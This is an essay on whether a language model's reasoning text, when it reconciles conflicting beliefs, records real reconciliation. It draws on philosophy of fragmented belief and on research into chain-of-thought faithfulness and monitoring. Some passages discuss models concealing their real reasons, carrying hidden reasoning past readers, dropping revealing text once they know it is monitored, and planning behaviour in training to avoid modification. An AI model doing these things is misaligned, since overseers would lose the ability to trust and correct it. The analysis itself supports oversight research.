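# Whether reasoning text that reconciles conflicting beliefs shows a language model actually reconciling them

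## Divided beliefs and reasoning text in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. When a question involves conflicting information, this text often weighs the conflicting pieces and chooses between them. The text may not be a record of how the model decided, even though it reads like one. The network that produces it also does a great deal of computation that never appears in the text, and that computation may resolve the conflict before the model writes about it, or without the model writing about it at all. Philosophers have worked for some forty years on the related problem of how a person can hold contradictory beliefs and what happens when the person brings them together, and much of their vocabulary also applies to models.

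The standard example of divided beliefs comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis, who taught at Princeton, once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He allowed a margin of 20 degrees on each, which is too little for all three to be true. He never noticed the contradiction, and he never believed the conjunction of all three. Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments and that he reasoned from only one at a time, depending on the situation, so the contradiction did not come up. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railroad's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel.

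Once the fragmentation "was healed", Lewis's beliefs changed straightaway, and he came to think that the street and the railroad both run northeast-southwest. Neither fragment had contained that direction. He kept the belief the fragments shared, that the two are parallel, and dropped both of the old compass bearings. Lewis doesn't explain what healed the fragmentation. Suppose he had written the three beliefs in a notebook and concluded at the bottom of the page that both run northeast-southwest. A reader of the notebook would still not know whether he reached that conclusion by writing, or had worked it out on a walk that morning and written it up afterwards.

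### Fragmentation

Fragmentation is the division of a believer's information into parts that guide behaviour in different situations and may conflict. Each part, called a fragment, is available for some tasks or questions but not others.

Robert Stalnaker arrived at the idea of fragmented belief through his account of belief content. He took the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds, the ways things might be if the belief is true. This implies that anyone who believes some premises also believes everything that follows from them, so a student who believes the axioms of arithmetic already believes Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker answered that one person can be in two stable belief states at the same time, each of which shows in different kinds of situation. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) quotes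 *Inquiry* at length and illustrates the idea with a football fan. In one state the fan believes that it is raining, and in another he believes that if it rains, AC Milan's game is off. He need not believe that the game is off until he puts the two together. These two beliefs don't conflict, so fragmentation can separate compatible beliefs as well as contradictory ones.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan fills in Lewis's behaviour to show why we shouldn't describe him as having one inconsistent set of beliefs. When someone asks Egan's Lewis the way north, he points at right angles to the street if he is on Nassau Street, and along the tracks if he is on the train. Someone who held all three beliefs at once should be confused everywhere, and might give up or read about non-standard geometries. Lewis instead acts in each place as if he had a sensible map of Princeton, but the two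 maps are inconsistent with each other. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of belief to an atlas from which we pick a map to steer by.

Some of Egan's other cases involve no contradiction. Lucille cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether the name is Gretl, she says yes, of course. A friend of Egan's from graduate school was watching a film when a storm cut the power to the house, and went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. The friend knew that computers need electricity but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

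An atlas also needs an index that shows which map guides which behaviour. Egan argues that times and places can't serve as the index because two maps can be in use at once. He adapts a case of Stalnaker's in which a chess player, Ron, plays expertly while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice about their games. Ron's advice and his own moves come from different fragments of his beliefs at the same time. A language model would be in Ron's position if its written explanation and its answer came from different sources.

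### Elga and Rayo's model

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn the atlas into a decision theory. Standard decision theory gives an agent a single credence function, which assigns every proposition a probability between 0 and 1, and tells the agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility by that function. Elga and Rayo give the agent a family of credence functions instead. Each goes with a choice condition, a type of situation in which the agent has to choose. They call the whole list an access table. Lewis's table would look something like this:

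| Choice condition | What the credence function for it treats as near certain |
| --- | --- |
| Finding his way on Nassau Street | Street and railroad are parallel and run east-west |
| Finding his way on the train | Street and railroad are parallel and run north-south |

Each function satisfies the laws of probability on its own. In condition *c*, the agent should maximise expected utility using that condition's function, *P_c*. An agent whose table has only one row is the standard textbook agent.

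Elga and Rayo argue against modeling an agent with a single, slightly incoherent credence function. Suppose we ask only that the function *q* respect obvious entailments, so that *q*(A) ≤ *q*(B) whenever A obviously entails B. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, and so on up to Aₙ, then *q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(A₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ), so *q* also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, however hard it is to see. Long proofs are chains of such steps, so a single function that respects all the easy entailments respects the hard ones too, and nobody's credences are like that. With several functions, the agent can have each easy step available somewhere in the table without having them all in one place.

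Thinking is what moves the steps around. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

At a glance, Moriarty's sentence might well be true. Watson decides to think it over, one part at a time. The left half is true exactly when it is sunny, and the right half requires wind and no sun, so the whole sentence is a contradiction. In the model, attending to some sentences puts Watson in a new choice condition *c*, where a small amount of logical information *O_c* is obvious to him. Every row of his table then updates on that information, so *P_d*(·) becomes *P_d*(· | *O_c*) for each condition *d*. By the end, Moriarty's sentence has probability zero in every row, and Watson declines the bet. Elga and Rayo treat the choice of what to think about next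 as another choice under the same rule. Watson looks at a part he has not examined because he expects more from it than from going back over an old one or dwelling on a sweet childhood memory.

A train of thought therefore makes the agent more unified, because whatever becomes obvious in one condition becomes obvious in all the others. They call this a toy model. It assumes perfect memory, and they expect a more general version to exempt some rows from the update.

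A larger gap for the present question is that the model doesn't explain how conflicting beliefs are reconciled. The information that spreads through the table is logical, and the model assumes that no row rules it out. Lewis's rows disagree about compass directions. If each row is certain of its own bearing, this updating won't change either one, because a probability of 1 stays at 1 when one conditionalizes on anything consistent with it. Lewis could work through the logic of all his beliefs and still hold both of the conflicting ones. Something else has to determine which belief he gives up. Egan calls resolving such conflicts defragmentation and lists it as an open problem. Checking the evidence for each side and dropping the weaker belief seems pretty good to him, and inferring everything from the contradiction seems very bad, but he knows of no general theory.

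Fragmentation leaves some failures of reasoning unexplained even when no beliefs conflict. Bjerring and Tang point out, against Elga and Rayo in particular, that within a single fragment, an agent who knows the premises and the rules of inference knows every conclusion, however long the derivation. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a simpler objection in *Logical omniscience*. A poor chess player who allows a checkmate in two moves knew how the bishop moves and every other fact that the mate depends on. Such a player can typically put two or three of the relevant facts together but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models Schwarz knows of don't explain the difference. The difficulty is often how many facts must be combined at once, which a table of who knows what when doesn't record.

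### Norby's objection

In *Against fragmentation*, Aaron Norby doubts that fragments exist. Using a lightly altered version of Lewis's example, he asks what fragments are supposed to be psychologically. Memory does have real divisions. Knowledge about animals, for instance, seems to depend on a different system from knowledge about tools. But which memory comes to mind depends on cues, rehearsal and how recently it was last used, and these vary within a single system. You may fail to recall the capital of Oregon until you see the letters "Sal". A picture of an octopus can remind someone of her beliefs about octopuses but not her beliefs about spiders, even if the two sets of beliefs contradict each other and are stored in the same system. So fragments would not match any of the divisions that psychologists have found.

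Norby argues that if fragments are only a useful way of modelling people, they explain nothing. The theory's law would be that if you believe something, you will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But "active" here means only that the fragment is guiding what you do, so the law amounts to the claim that you act as if something is true when you are disposed to act as if it is true. One can give the law content by listing the actual conditions under which people use their beliefs, but then the list provides the explanation and the fragments are unnecessary.

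The theory would count too many things as beliefs if it required only that a believer act on the belief in *some* circumstances. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I may go along with your description to keep the conversation moving, even though I know the tooth isn't gold. In that conversation I act as if it were gold, but I don't believe it. The same worry applies to a language model instructed to play a part or to assume something for the sake of argument.

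Defenders have replied in two incompatible ways. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, say that fragments are real, separate data structures in memory that the mind can open independently. Contradictory beliefs set off a revision if they are in the same fragment, but need not if they are in different ones. This view makes predictions that a single web of belief does not. A dog that learns in one room that a bell means food, and unlearns it in a second room, will salivate at the bell again when it returns to the first, with no new training. When people guess twice at a figure, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, the mean of their guesses is on average more accurate than a single guess, and the gain is larger when the guesses are three weeks apart. If both guesses drew on everything the person knew, the second should add only noise.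 Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the delay lets people draw on a different fragment.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, by contrast, make no claim about the underlying machinery. Ordinary decision theory does not say how a brain stores a probability of one third, and they argue that an access table, which lists the information available to a person under each condition, need not say how a brain stores a fragment. The table is more than a list of dispositions because its conditions must be coarse enough to be systematic while still capturing most of what the person does. In their example, Jack can give Beatrice Ogden's apartment number when he hears her name but cannot produce her name from the number. The two rows that describe this also predict behavior beyond those two questions, such as that he could redirect a letter addressed to her but could not greet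 her by name through her door. Schwarz, in an older blog post, sets a similar standard. The best explanation of some actions must be that the person believes something, the best explanation of others must be that the person does not believe it, and a change of belief in between must not account for the difference.

*Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, a chapter in the same volume as Egan's, sums up the danger: fragments threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". I think Norby is right about fragments that a theorist posits after seeing the behaviour, and some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's explanations have this problem, since they often don't specify which change of context activated which fragment. The objection is weaker when someone specifies the conditions beforehand and the behaviour then follows them. That is hard to arrange with people, because asking a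 person one question changes how they will interpret the next. It is easy with a language model, because an experimenter can start the same model from the same state a thousand times and change one line of the prompt.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions are good, and further training teaches it to answer questions. In ordinary use, the weights don't change after that. The model therefore has information both in its weights, which store what it learned in training, and in its context, which is the text it is currently processing. The context includes the user's question, any documents that came with it, and everything the model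 has written so far.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token. The network turns each token in the context into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. Each layer revises the list at every position, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. The network computes the probabilities for the next token from the final layer's list at the last position. The software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again, so a page of reasoning text takes hundreds of forward passes.

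When a language model processes a new token, it can use activations from earlier positions, but information moves only upward through the layers. A result computed at layer 40 is available to later layers at the next position, but never to layer 5. It can reach the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token, which then becomes input. Without writing, a chain of dependent steps can be no longer than the number of layers, but writing lets the chain continue. This is at least a candidate for the kind of limit that Schwarz found missing from fragmentation models, a limit on how much can be brought together at once, and here it follows from the model's architecture.

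Reasoning text can contribute to a model's computation, but that doesn't mean a given passage did. A model with dozens of layers can compute a lot in its activations without writing it down. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about a hundred thousand conveys at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it contain thousands of numbers per layer. A model could settle a conflict in its activations and then write a paragraph in which the conflict still appears open.

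The philosophers' model partly fits language models. A prompt is much like a choice condition, since it affects which information in the weights gets used without changing the weights. A sentence of reasoning text changes the context, so it can move the language model into a new condition, much as hearing the name "Gretl" does for Lucille. But Watson's insights spread to every row of his table and stay there, whereas an insight that a language model writes down is available only to what comes later in the same context. The weights don't change, so a new conversation without that text starts from the same state as before.

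### Three senses of integration

People who say that reasoning "integrates" a model's information may mean any of three things, and Princeton will do for all of them.

Combining means using two compatible pieces of information to reach a conclusion that neither gives alone. For example, a model has learned that Nassau Street runs parallel to the railroad and that the railroad runs northeast-southwest, and it uses both to answer that the street runs northeast-southwest.

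A model reconciles two conflicting pieces of information when it weighs them against each other and revises or drops one. For example, the context might contain a tourist leaflet that shows a street running due north, when the model learned in training that the street runs in a different direction. The model reconciles the two if it weighs the leaflet against what it learned and discards the leaflet.

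A model unifies conflicting beliefs when it ends up with one belief that guides its behaviour in all relevant situations. It then gives the same direction whether the user asks for a compass bearing, a walking route to the station or a sketch map, and whether or not the earlier discussion is still in the context.

Lewis seems to have done all of this at once, which makes the senses easy to confuse. Watson's train of thought combines his beliefs and, given his perfect memory, unifies them, but he has no conflict to reconcile. People can also accept a correction without it unifying their beliefs. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, described by Bendaña and Mandelbaum, participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. They read in the fifth that the room where the fire started had held oil paint and gas cylinders, and in the next that it had not. Ten minutes later, over 90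 percent of them could report the correction. Yet 90 percent of those who had seen it still used the paint or the gas to explain the fire. Asked why it had spread so quickly, one answered that oil fires are hard to put out. Anyone who saw only the participants' statements about the correction would have thought they had stopped relying on the retracted information.

Divided beliefs are sometimes better than unified ones. Egan argues that a believer with unreliable ways of forming beliefs can do better by keeping the doubtful ones separate from the rest, so that they misdirect fewer of the believer's actions. Language models read whatever users give them, including false text, and a model that let every such text revise everything it had learned would perform worse.

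### Beliefs and wants

Divided beliefs also make it harder to tell what a model wants. We usually infer what someone wants from what they do, assuming they act in ways that would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. To do that, we need to know which beliefs guided the action. If Egan's friend climbed the stairs guided by the belief that the computer worked, the friend wanted to check email. If the knowledge about the power cut guided the climb, we have to find some other wish to explain it, perhaps to get away from the dark living room. Elga and Rayo note that values could be fragmented too, with each row of the table holding its own, and then a change in behaviour between situations might come from either the beliefs or the values.

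Suppose a model recommends a hotel even though a document in its context reports that the hotel has closed. The model may not have used the information about the closure when making the recommendation, which would be a failure of access. Or it may have used that information but had some other reason, acquired in training, to steer users to that hotel, which would be a conflict of aims. A developer would fix these two problems in different ways. If the reasoning text mentions the closure and the model still recommends the hotel, a reader will tend to suspect a conflict of aims, but that suspicion is justified only if the reasoning text helped produce the answer.

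## Three views of what reconciling text shows

Suppose the model from the hotel example now writes, before answering, that a guidebook lists the hotel as open, that a more recent notice reports it closed, and that the notice is more likely to be right. It then recommends a different hotel. Some researchers would say that the model reached its recommendation by writing those sentences. Others suspect that it had already chosen the other hotel and that the sentences present that choice in a way readers find sensible. A third group, mostly philosophers, cares more about which hotels the model goes on to recommend, in this conversation and elsewhere, than about how it reached this recommendation. Few people hold the same view about every case.

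### The writing does the integrating

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) is a position paper by some forty researchers on catching AI misbehaviour by reading reasoning text. It starts from the premise that hard tasks require working memory, a place to keep intermediate results so that further reasoning can build on them. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, has to use the text for this when a task needs more dependent steps than its layers can perform.

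Suppose, for illustration, that a network has 80 layers and each step of some kind of reasoning takes four of them. One forward pass then has room for 20 steps in a row. A 21st step needs the result of the 20th, which is only available at the top of the network, so the model has to write a token and start again from layer 1. If it writes 100 tokens, it has room for about 2,000 steps.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that, for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it contains. They call this the externalized reasoning property. They expect the text to stay readable because models learn from human writing and tend to go on using words as people do, though the architecture doesn't guarantee this, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. They claim that some of the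 relevant reasoning must appear in the text, but not that all of it does.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, thinks researchers underrate how unusual it is to have a readable chain of thought. Most methods for decoding a network's activations produce long lists of features that are hard to interpret, and they only approximate the network's behaviour. If someone invented a component that could replace part of a network with no loss of performance and describe in plain English what that part was doing, researchers would call it a breakthrough. nostalgebraist argues that the chain of thought is already such a component for reasoning that takes many passes, because any information passed from one serial step to the next has to go through it.

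Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud, where a task requires a model to write out its reasoning, from the propensity to do so, where the model only tends to. Reasoning text often reveals misbehaviour in phrases such as "Let's hack", which helps with monitoring, but models may write these phrases only from propensity. That propensity could disappear if training penalised long reasoning or if the model learned that someone reads the text. Necessity is harder to train away, because training can't make a given network pass a result from a later layer back to an earlier one. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of the revealing text that researchers have collected comes from necessity and how much from propensity, and they note that the usual tests of reasoning text don't separate the two.

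How far the argument extends to conflicting information depends on how the model has to resolve the conflict. What matters is how many steps must wait for one another, and weighing evidence often involves few. When the pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule in logarithmic form is a sum:

log odds of H after the evidence = log odds of H before it + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each *w* is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that piece of evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A network can compute all the *w*'s in parallel and add them in a few layers, so it could in principle weigh the tourist leaflet against ten maps in a single pass.

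Other conflicts do need a long chain of steps to resolve. Suppose a program's manual gives its output for some input as 7, a colleague's note gives it as 9, and the model can't run the program. To find out which is right, the model has to trace the program line by line, and each line depends on the values left by the previous one. Nobody knows a general way to shorten this by doing the steps in parallel. A model that reliably gets long cases like this right, without having seen the answers before, is very probably doing much of the tracing in the text.

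Writing can also help, independently of depth, by cueing a fact about the street that the question alone didn't, as the name "Gretl" does for Lucille. Every later forward pass then has both that fact and the leaflet in its context. Elga and Rayo's Watson makes progress in a similar way, by attending to one part of a sentence at a time. This argument probably fits cases like Lewis's better than the one about depth, since they involve only three beliefs and a little geometry. But it is weaker, because it explains why writing might help without ruling out that the model retrieved both facts silently.

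Known cases of misleading reasoning text are only weak evidence against the argument from depth. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful* makes this point about a paper in which models used hints without mentioning them. Noticing an easy hint takes little enough computation to fit within one forward pass. The commenter hopes that reading a model's reasoning will reveal plans too long to fit, such as working out how to behave in training to avoid being modified.

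A more serious difficulty is that models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expected fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models became able to do more complex reasoning in their activations. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), frontier models' growing abilities without a chain of thought already cast doubt on the future of monitoring. The paper proposes training models directly to write informative reasoning, and it reports gains in several settings. But a model trained this way writes informatively because of a learned propensity, not because the task requires it to reason in the text. The argument from depth still holds for any network with a fixed number of layers, but it applies to fewer of the conflicts that users bring.

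### The writing narrates

When a model can reach the answer in one forward pass, the argument from depth gives no reason to think the text contributed anything. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after its conclusion is already guaranteed. Such reasoning doesn't change the answer, so they see no strong reason to expect it to be faithful, that is, to accurately describe how the model reached the answer.

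The way developers train reasoning models supports this. The usual method rewards a correct final answer and leaves the text before it unscored. Write *q* for the question, *t* for the reasoning text, *a* for the answer and *R*(*a*) for the reward. The expected reward on the question is

Σ_t *p*(*t* | *q*) · Σ_a *p*(*a* | *q*, *t*) · *R*(*a*)

Suppose the model would give the same answers with the same probabilities whatever it had written. The inner sum is then the same for every *t*, and since the probabilities *p*(*t* | *q*) add up to 1, the expected reward doesn't depend on which texts the model tends to write. The reward therefore doesn't favour an accurate account of the computation over an inaccurate one. If the answer does depend on the text, the reward favours texts that lead to correct answers. Korbak and colleagues compare the text to activations, which training also shapes only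 through their contribution to the result.

When the reward doesn't favor one kind of reasoning text over another, the text keeps the traits it got from other sources, and much of that comes from human writing. People who argue for a claim in print have often settled on it first, looked for arguments afterwards, and published a tidied version of the best one they found. People arguing online rarely admit that they are afraid of looking foolish. A model that has learned from millions of such arguments has had much more practice at producing reasons that fit a conclusion than at reporting what caused it.

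Later training can make this worse. Korbak and colleagues describe several kinds of pressure on reasoning text. Developers may score the steps directly, for instance for brevity or for avoiding offensive content. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and be influenced by it. Even if they see only the answers, training a model to write answers that look good may also change its reasoning, because much the same weights produce both. Text that reconciles two sources seems especially exposed to this pressure. A paragraph that presents the merits of each source before favoring one looks careful, so a rater will tend to like it whether or not the model weighed them.

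Many researchers treat the text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in their models or datasets also presented them as a way to make the model interpretable. The share was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems. Those samples are small, but in both fields a wrong account of why a system acted could do harm.

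The argument from training doesn't rule out honest reporting, however, because a lack of pressure towards accuracy isn't pressure against it. Rewarding correct answers also puts hardly any direct pressure on a model to write grammatically, yet reasoning text is mostly grammatical because the model learned the habit from human writing and kept it. Honest reporting could persist in the same way. The comparison is limited, though, because good grammar is much more common in human writing than frank statements of what influenced the writer.

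Nostalgebraist's account separates several things that people call unfaithful and gives a reason to expect each under different conditions. Researchers often test whether the question affects the answer only through the reasoning text. A model can fail this test and still write accurate text. If the question is easy, one process inside the network may produce both the text and the answer. The text then accurately reflects what the model had already worked out, even though the answer doesn't depend on it. This should become more common as models improve, since more questions will be easy for them.

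To illustrate such tests, nostalgebraist imagines being asked which language most people speak in Paris. Before you can answer, a machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control in time for the last word. The test counts you as unfaithful if you say "French", because that doesn't follow from "your" reasoning, so you can pass only by saying "Italian", which you know is false. Ignoring the planted argument shows that you had another source for the answer, but not that you invent the reasons you give when nobody interferes.

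Leaving things out is a second kind, and nostalgebraist expects it everywhere, since people also can't list everything that influences a decision. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava use this point to argue against the common practice of calling reasoning unfaithful when it fails to mention a hint that changed the answer. A transformer's computation is spread over many components, so describing it in prose loses some of it. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

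Concealment is the kind to worry about. A model might write that the answer is A because of B when its actual reason is C, and it might even use the wording to carry C forward in a form readers can't see. Here nostalgebraist does expect trouble, but only where training pushes hard enough against revealing the real reasoning. Without that pressure, thinking in plain language is useful to a model for the same reasons it is useful to people.

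A reconciling passage could fit any of these views. Suppose a model disregards the leaflet partly because it looks unreliable and partly because the user seems to want a shorter walk, but mentions only the unreliability. The omission hardly matters if the unreliability was enough on its own. But if the model would have kept the leaflet for a user who liked long walks, the text omits the reason that decided the conflict, and "incomplete" understates the problem.

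### Behaviour is what counts

Some philosophers would object that both sides have been arguing about how the model came to a belief, when the important question is whether it has one. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the idea that a model, like a library, passes on what people have written without believing any of it. They defend this idea for much new text, since new sentences can inherit their meaning from the human sentences they derive from. The idea is harder to defend when a model makes up a name for a new thing and uses it to refer to that thing, because nobody used the name that way in the training text. This difficulty would not arise if models had beliefs, desires and intentions of their own.

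Whether reasoning text shows a model reconciling its beliefs depends partly on what it takes to have a belief. According to interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald trace to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, there is no further fact about whether it "really" has them. The system doesn't need an internal part that corresponds to each belief, and it doesn't need to be conscious or intelligent. Lederman and Mahowald don't commit themselves to the theory, but they claim that if it is true, there is evidence that language models have such attitudes. Dennett put the condition in terms of prediction. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes his claim that a system whose behaviour we predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the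 fullest sense of the word a believer".

An interpretationist can therefore accept that a model has reconciled the leaflet with what it learned without asking whether the text caused the reconciliation. If the model afterwards gives the right compass bearing, sends the user the right way to the station and draws the map correctly, it believes that the street runs northeast-southwest. Lewis likewise believed this after his beliefs changed, whether that happened while he was walking or while he was writing in a notebook.

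Schwarz, however, argues from an interpretationist starting point that attributing divided beliefs to someone should be a last resort, because a simple, undivided interpretation usually explains behaviour better. If you tell him you are a vegetarian while eating a steak, he will first wonder whether you meant it or use the word in an unusual way, rather than conclude that one fragment of you is a vegetarian. A split-brain patient who correctly points at an object while sincerely denying that they know where it is makes a better case for divided beliefs. The same caution applies to a model that writes that the leaflet is wrong and then gives directions from it. The model may have understood the request as asking what the leaflet's directions are, in which case there are no divided beliefs to explain.

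Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply this kind of caution to research methods and want researchers to observe models across many situations before looking for beliefs inside them. They are not strict interpretationists, since they largely set aside whether models have mental states at all. They support their recommendation with an example from neuroscience, the weakly electric fish, which senses its surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had studied the responses of these fish with signals that covered the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly resemble communication between fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When they then applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

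Friedman and Duede's most useful point for reconciliation is the distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the stakes. A model that settles a conflict in favour of the leaflet might believe the leaflet or only accept it, and the reasoning text could be the same either way. To tell these apart, an experimenter would change the stakes while holding the evidence fixed, and then do the reverse. The model's instructions, the wording of the question, the available tools and how much of the conversation remains in context can also vary.

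The interpretationist can't entirely ignore how a model reaches its answers internally, because how it would respond to an altered step in its reasoning is also part of its behavior. Two models might give identical directions in every ordinary conversation, but one might follow an altered step while the other corrects it. An interpretation that predicts their ordinary answers but not this difference is incomplete.

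### Looking inside the model

Interpretationists have disagreed about which evidence to use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) recounts how Davidson proposed in 1973 to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. Lewis replied the next year with a version in which the interpreter has all the physical facts about the person. Nobody has had all those facts about a human being, but researchers with access to a language model's weights have something very close for the model.

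In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose looking inside a model for a representation of truth, some way in which the network marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark to determine what to write. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering a dollar if the event they pick happens. A model can't collect the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about it. Its behaviour is almost entirely text, but researchers can read and change any of its activations. The standard tool for finding a representation of truth is a probe, a small classifier that uses only the activations to predict whether the model takes a sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein also worry that a model might recommend job candidates on the basis of race and justify its choices on other grounds, and that we would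 have no good way of finding out without checking its internal reasons.

They set four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires that the probe's readings be mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to be right. Coherence requires that a sentence and its paraphrase get the same verdict, that a sentence and its negation get opposite ones, and that the method also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity requires that the representation take the same form for different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers. Use requires that the model use the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test this by changing the activations passed to later layers so that they represent a true statement as false, then checking whether the model's answers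 get worse.

Probes that meet only one condition have proved unreliable. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a method that had found apparent beliefs with over 80 percent accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even though the probes had trained on some other negations. The probes had therefore not picked up truth in general. Many other properties coincide with truth on a list of settled facts, including being easy to verify online. When a document in the context conflicts with a model's training, a probe might also pick up which claims appear in the document instead of which ones the model believes. To rule that out, the test set would need to include documents that are wrong.

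Requiring coherence is a particular problem for divided beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require it partly because it lets us understand a model as representing the world in roughly one way. A fragmented model represents the world differently under different prompts, so by this standard it has less of a belief about the street, whereas Lewis or Egan would say it has two. Friedman and Duede argue that it is hard to see how probing could discover fragmented beliefs, because finding them takes observation across many contexts. This is a fair criticism of a probe run in a single setting, but an experimenter could run the same probe under many prompts and record the verdicts for each, which would give something close to Elga and Rayo's access table. The verdicts would then need to be coherent only within each row, and disagreement between rows would be a finding about the model.

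Many philosophers in this debate want evidence from both a model's internal representations and its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines internal representations and dispositions to act, and Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use already connects internal representations to output. In the hotel example, the two kinds of evidence could also point to different moments. A probe might show that the model treated the hotel as closed before the first word of its reasoning, while the behaviour a user can see shows only that it ended up recommending somewhere else.

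### Where the views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on four points:

| | The writing integrates | The writing narrates | Behaviour is what counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the answer is settled | During the writing, if the task needs it | Before the writing, or very early in it | Relevant only through what the model would do |
| Whether integration can be silent | Only if few steps depend on one another | Yes, and often | Yes, and the belief is no less real |
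| Whether the content of the text matters | Yes: a changed step should change the answer | Hardly: other text would leave the answer as it was | Altered text is one more situation to observe |
| Whether the result lasts | While the text stays in the context | As long as the hidden process gives the same result | It has to, wherever we attribute the belief |

Timing is the most direct point of disagreement, but it doesn't settle the question alone. A model might lean towards the notice about the hotel from the start and still change its recommendation if, halfway through its reasoning, it works out that the notice concerns another hotel with the same name. An early leaning alone doesn't meet Lanham and colleagues' definition, which requires a guaranteed conclusion, so the answer must also stay the same whatever the model might plausibly go on to write.

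A model that can integrate information without writing may still have relied on writing on a given occasion, just as a person who can add two numbers mentally may still add them on paper and copy the answer. When a model resolves a kind of conflict that it can't resolve without writing, it is safer to conclude that the writing helped.

Lanham and colleagues raise the possibility that reasoning text helps a model because the extra tokens give it more computation before it has to answer, not because of the text's content. If so, cutting the text would hurt the model's performance even though the written argument was only narration and played no part in the model's success.

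Whether a reconciliation lasts depends on what we count as the believer. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment and which a neural network would encode in its activations, from dispositional ones, which it would encode in its weights. A reconciliation during a conversation changes the activations but not the weights, so by that standard the model has made a judgement without changing its dispositional beliefs. But one could instead treat each conversation as an agent with its own beliefs and desires, and then a reconciliation that holds until the conversation ends lasts as long as the agent does. The believer could also be a language agent, a program that runs a model repeatedly and saves notes between runs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for such an agent's belief is a sentence in its stored notes, so a reconciliation that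 it saves could itself be the new belief.

The views predict different results if the reasoning text is deleted. Suppose an experimenter removes the text but keeps the guidebook and the notice, then asks for a hotel again and makes the model answer immediately. If writing the text did the reconciling, the model should often go back to recommending the closed hotel. If a hidden process did it, that process can run again on the same documents, so the model should still recommend the other hotel.

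## How to measure how much of the integration runs through the text

Deleting the reasoning text is informative only if the model used both documents. A model that always follows the last document would recommend the same hotel with or without the text, even though it reconciled nothing. An experimenter therefore needs to measure whether the answer depends on both documents and how much of that dependence runs through the text.

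### Testing whether the answer depends on both facts

Combining is the simpler case. Suppose a prompt describes a made-up street, so that the model can't know its direction from training. According to the prompt, the street runs parallel to a railroad, and the railroad runs northeast-southwest. An experimenter can change "parallel" to "at right angles", change the railroad's direction to northwest-southeast, or change both. This is a factorial test. The table gives invented rates at which two models might answer that the street runs northeast-southwest:

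| Street and railroad | Railroad's direction | Model that combines the facts | Model that repeats the railroad's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel | Northeast-southwest | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| At right angles | Northeast-southwest | 0.05 | 0.95 |
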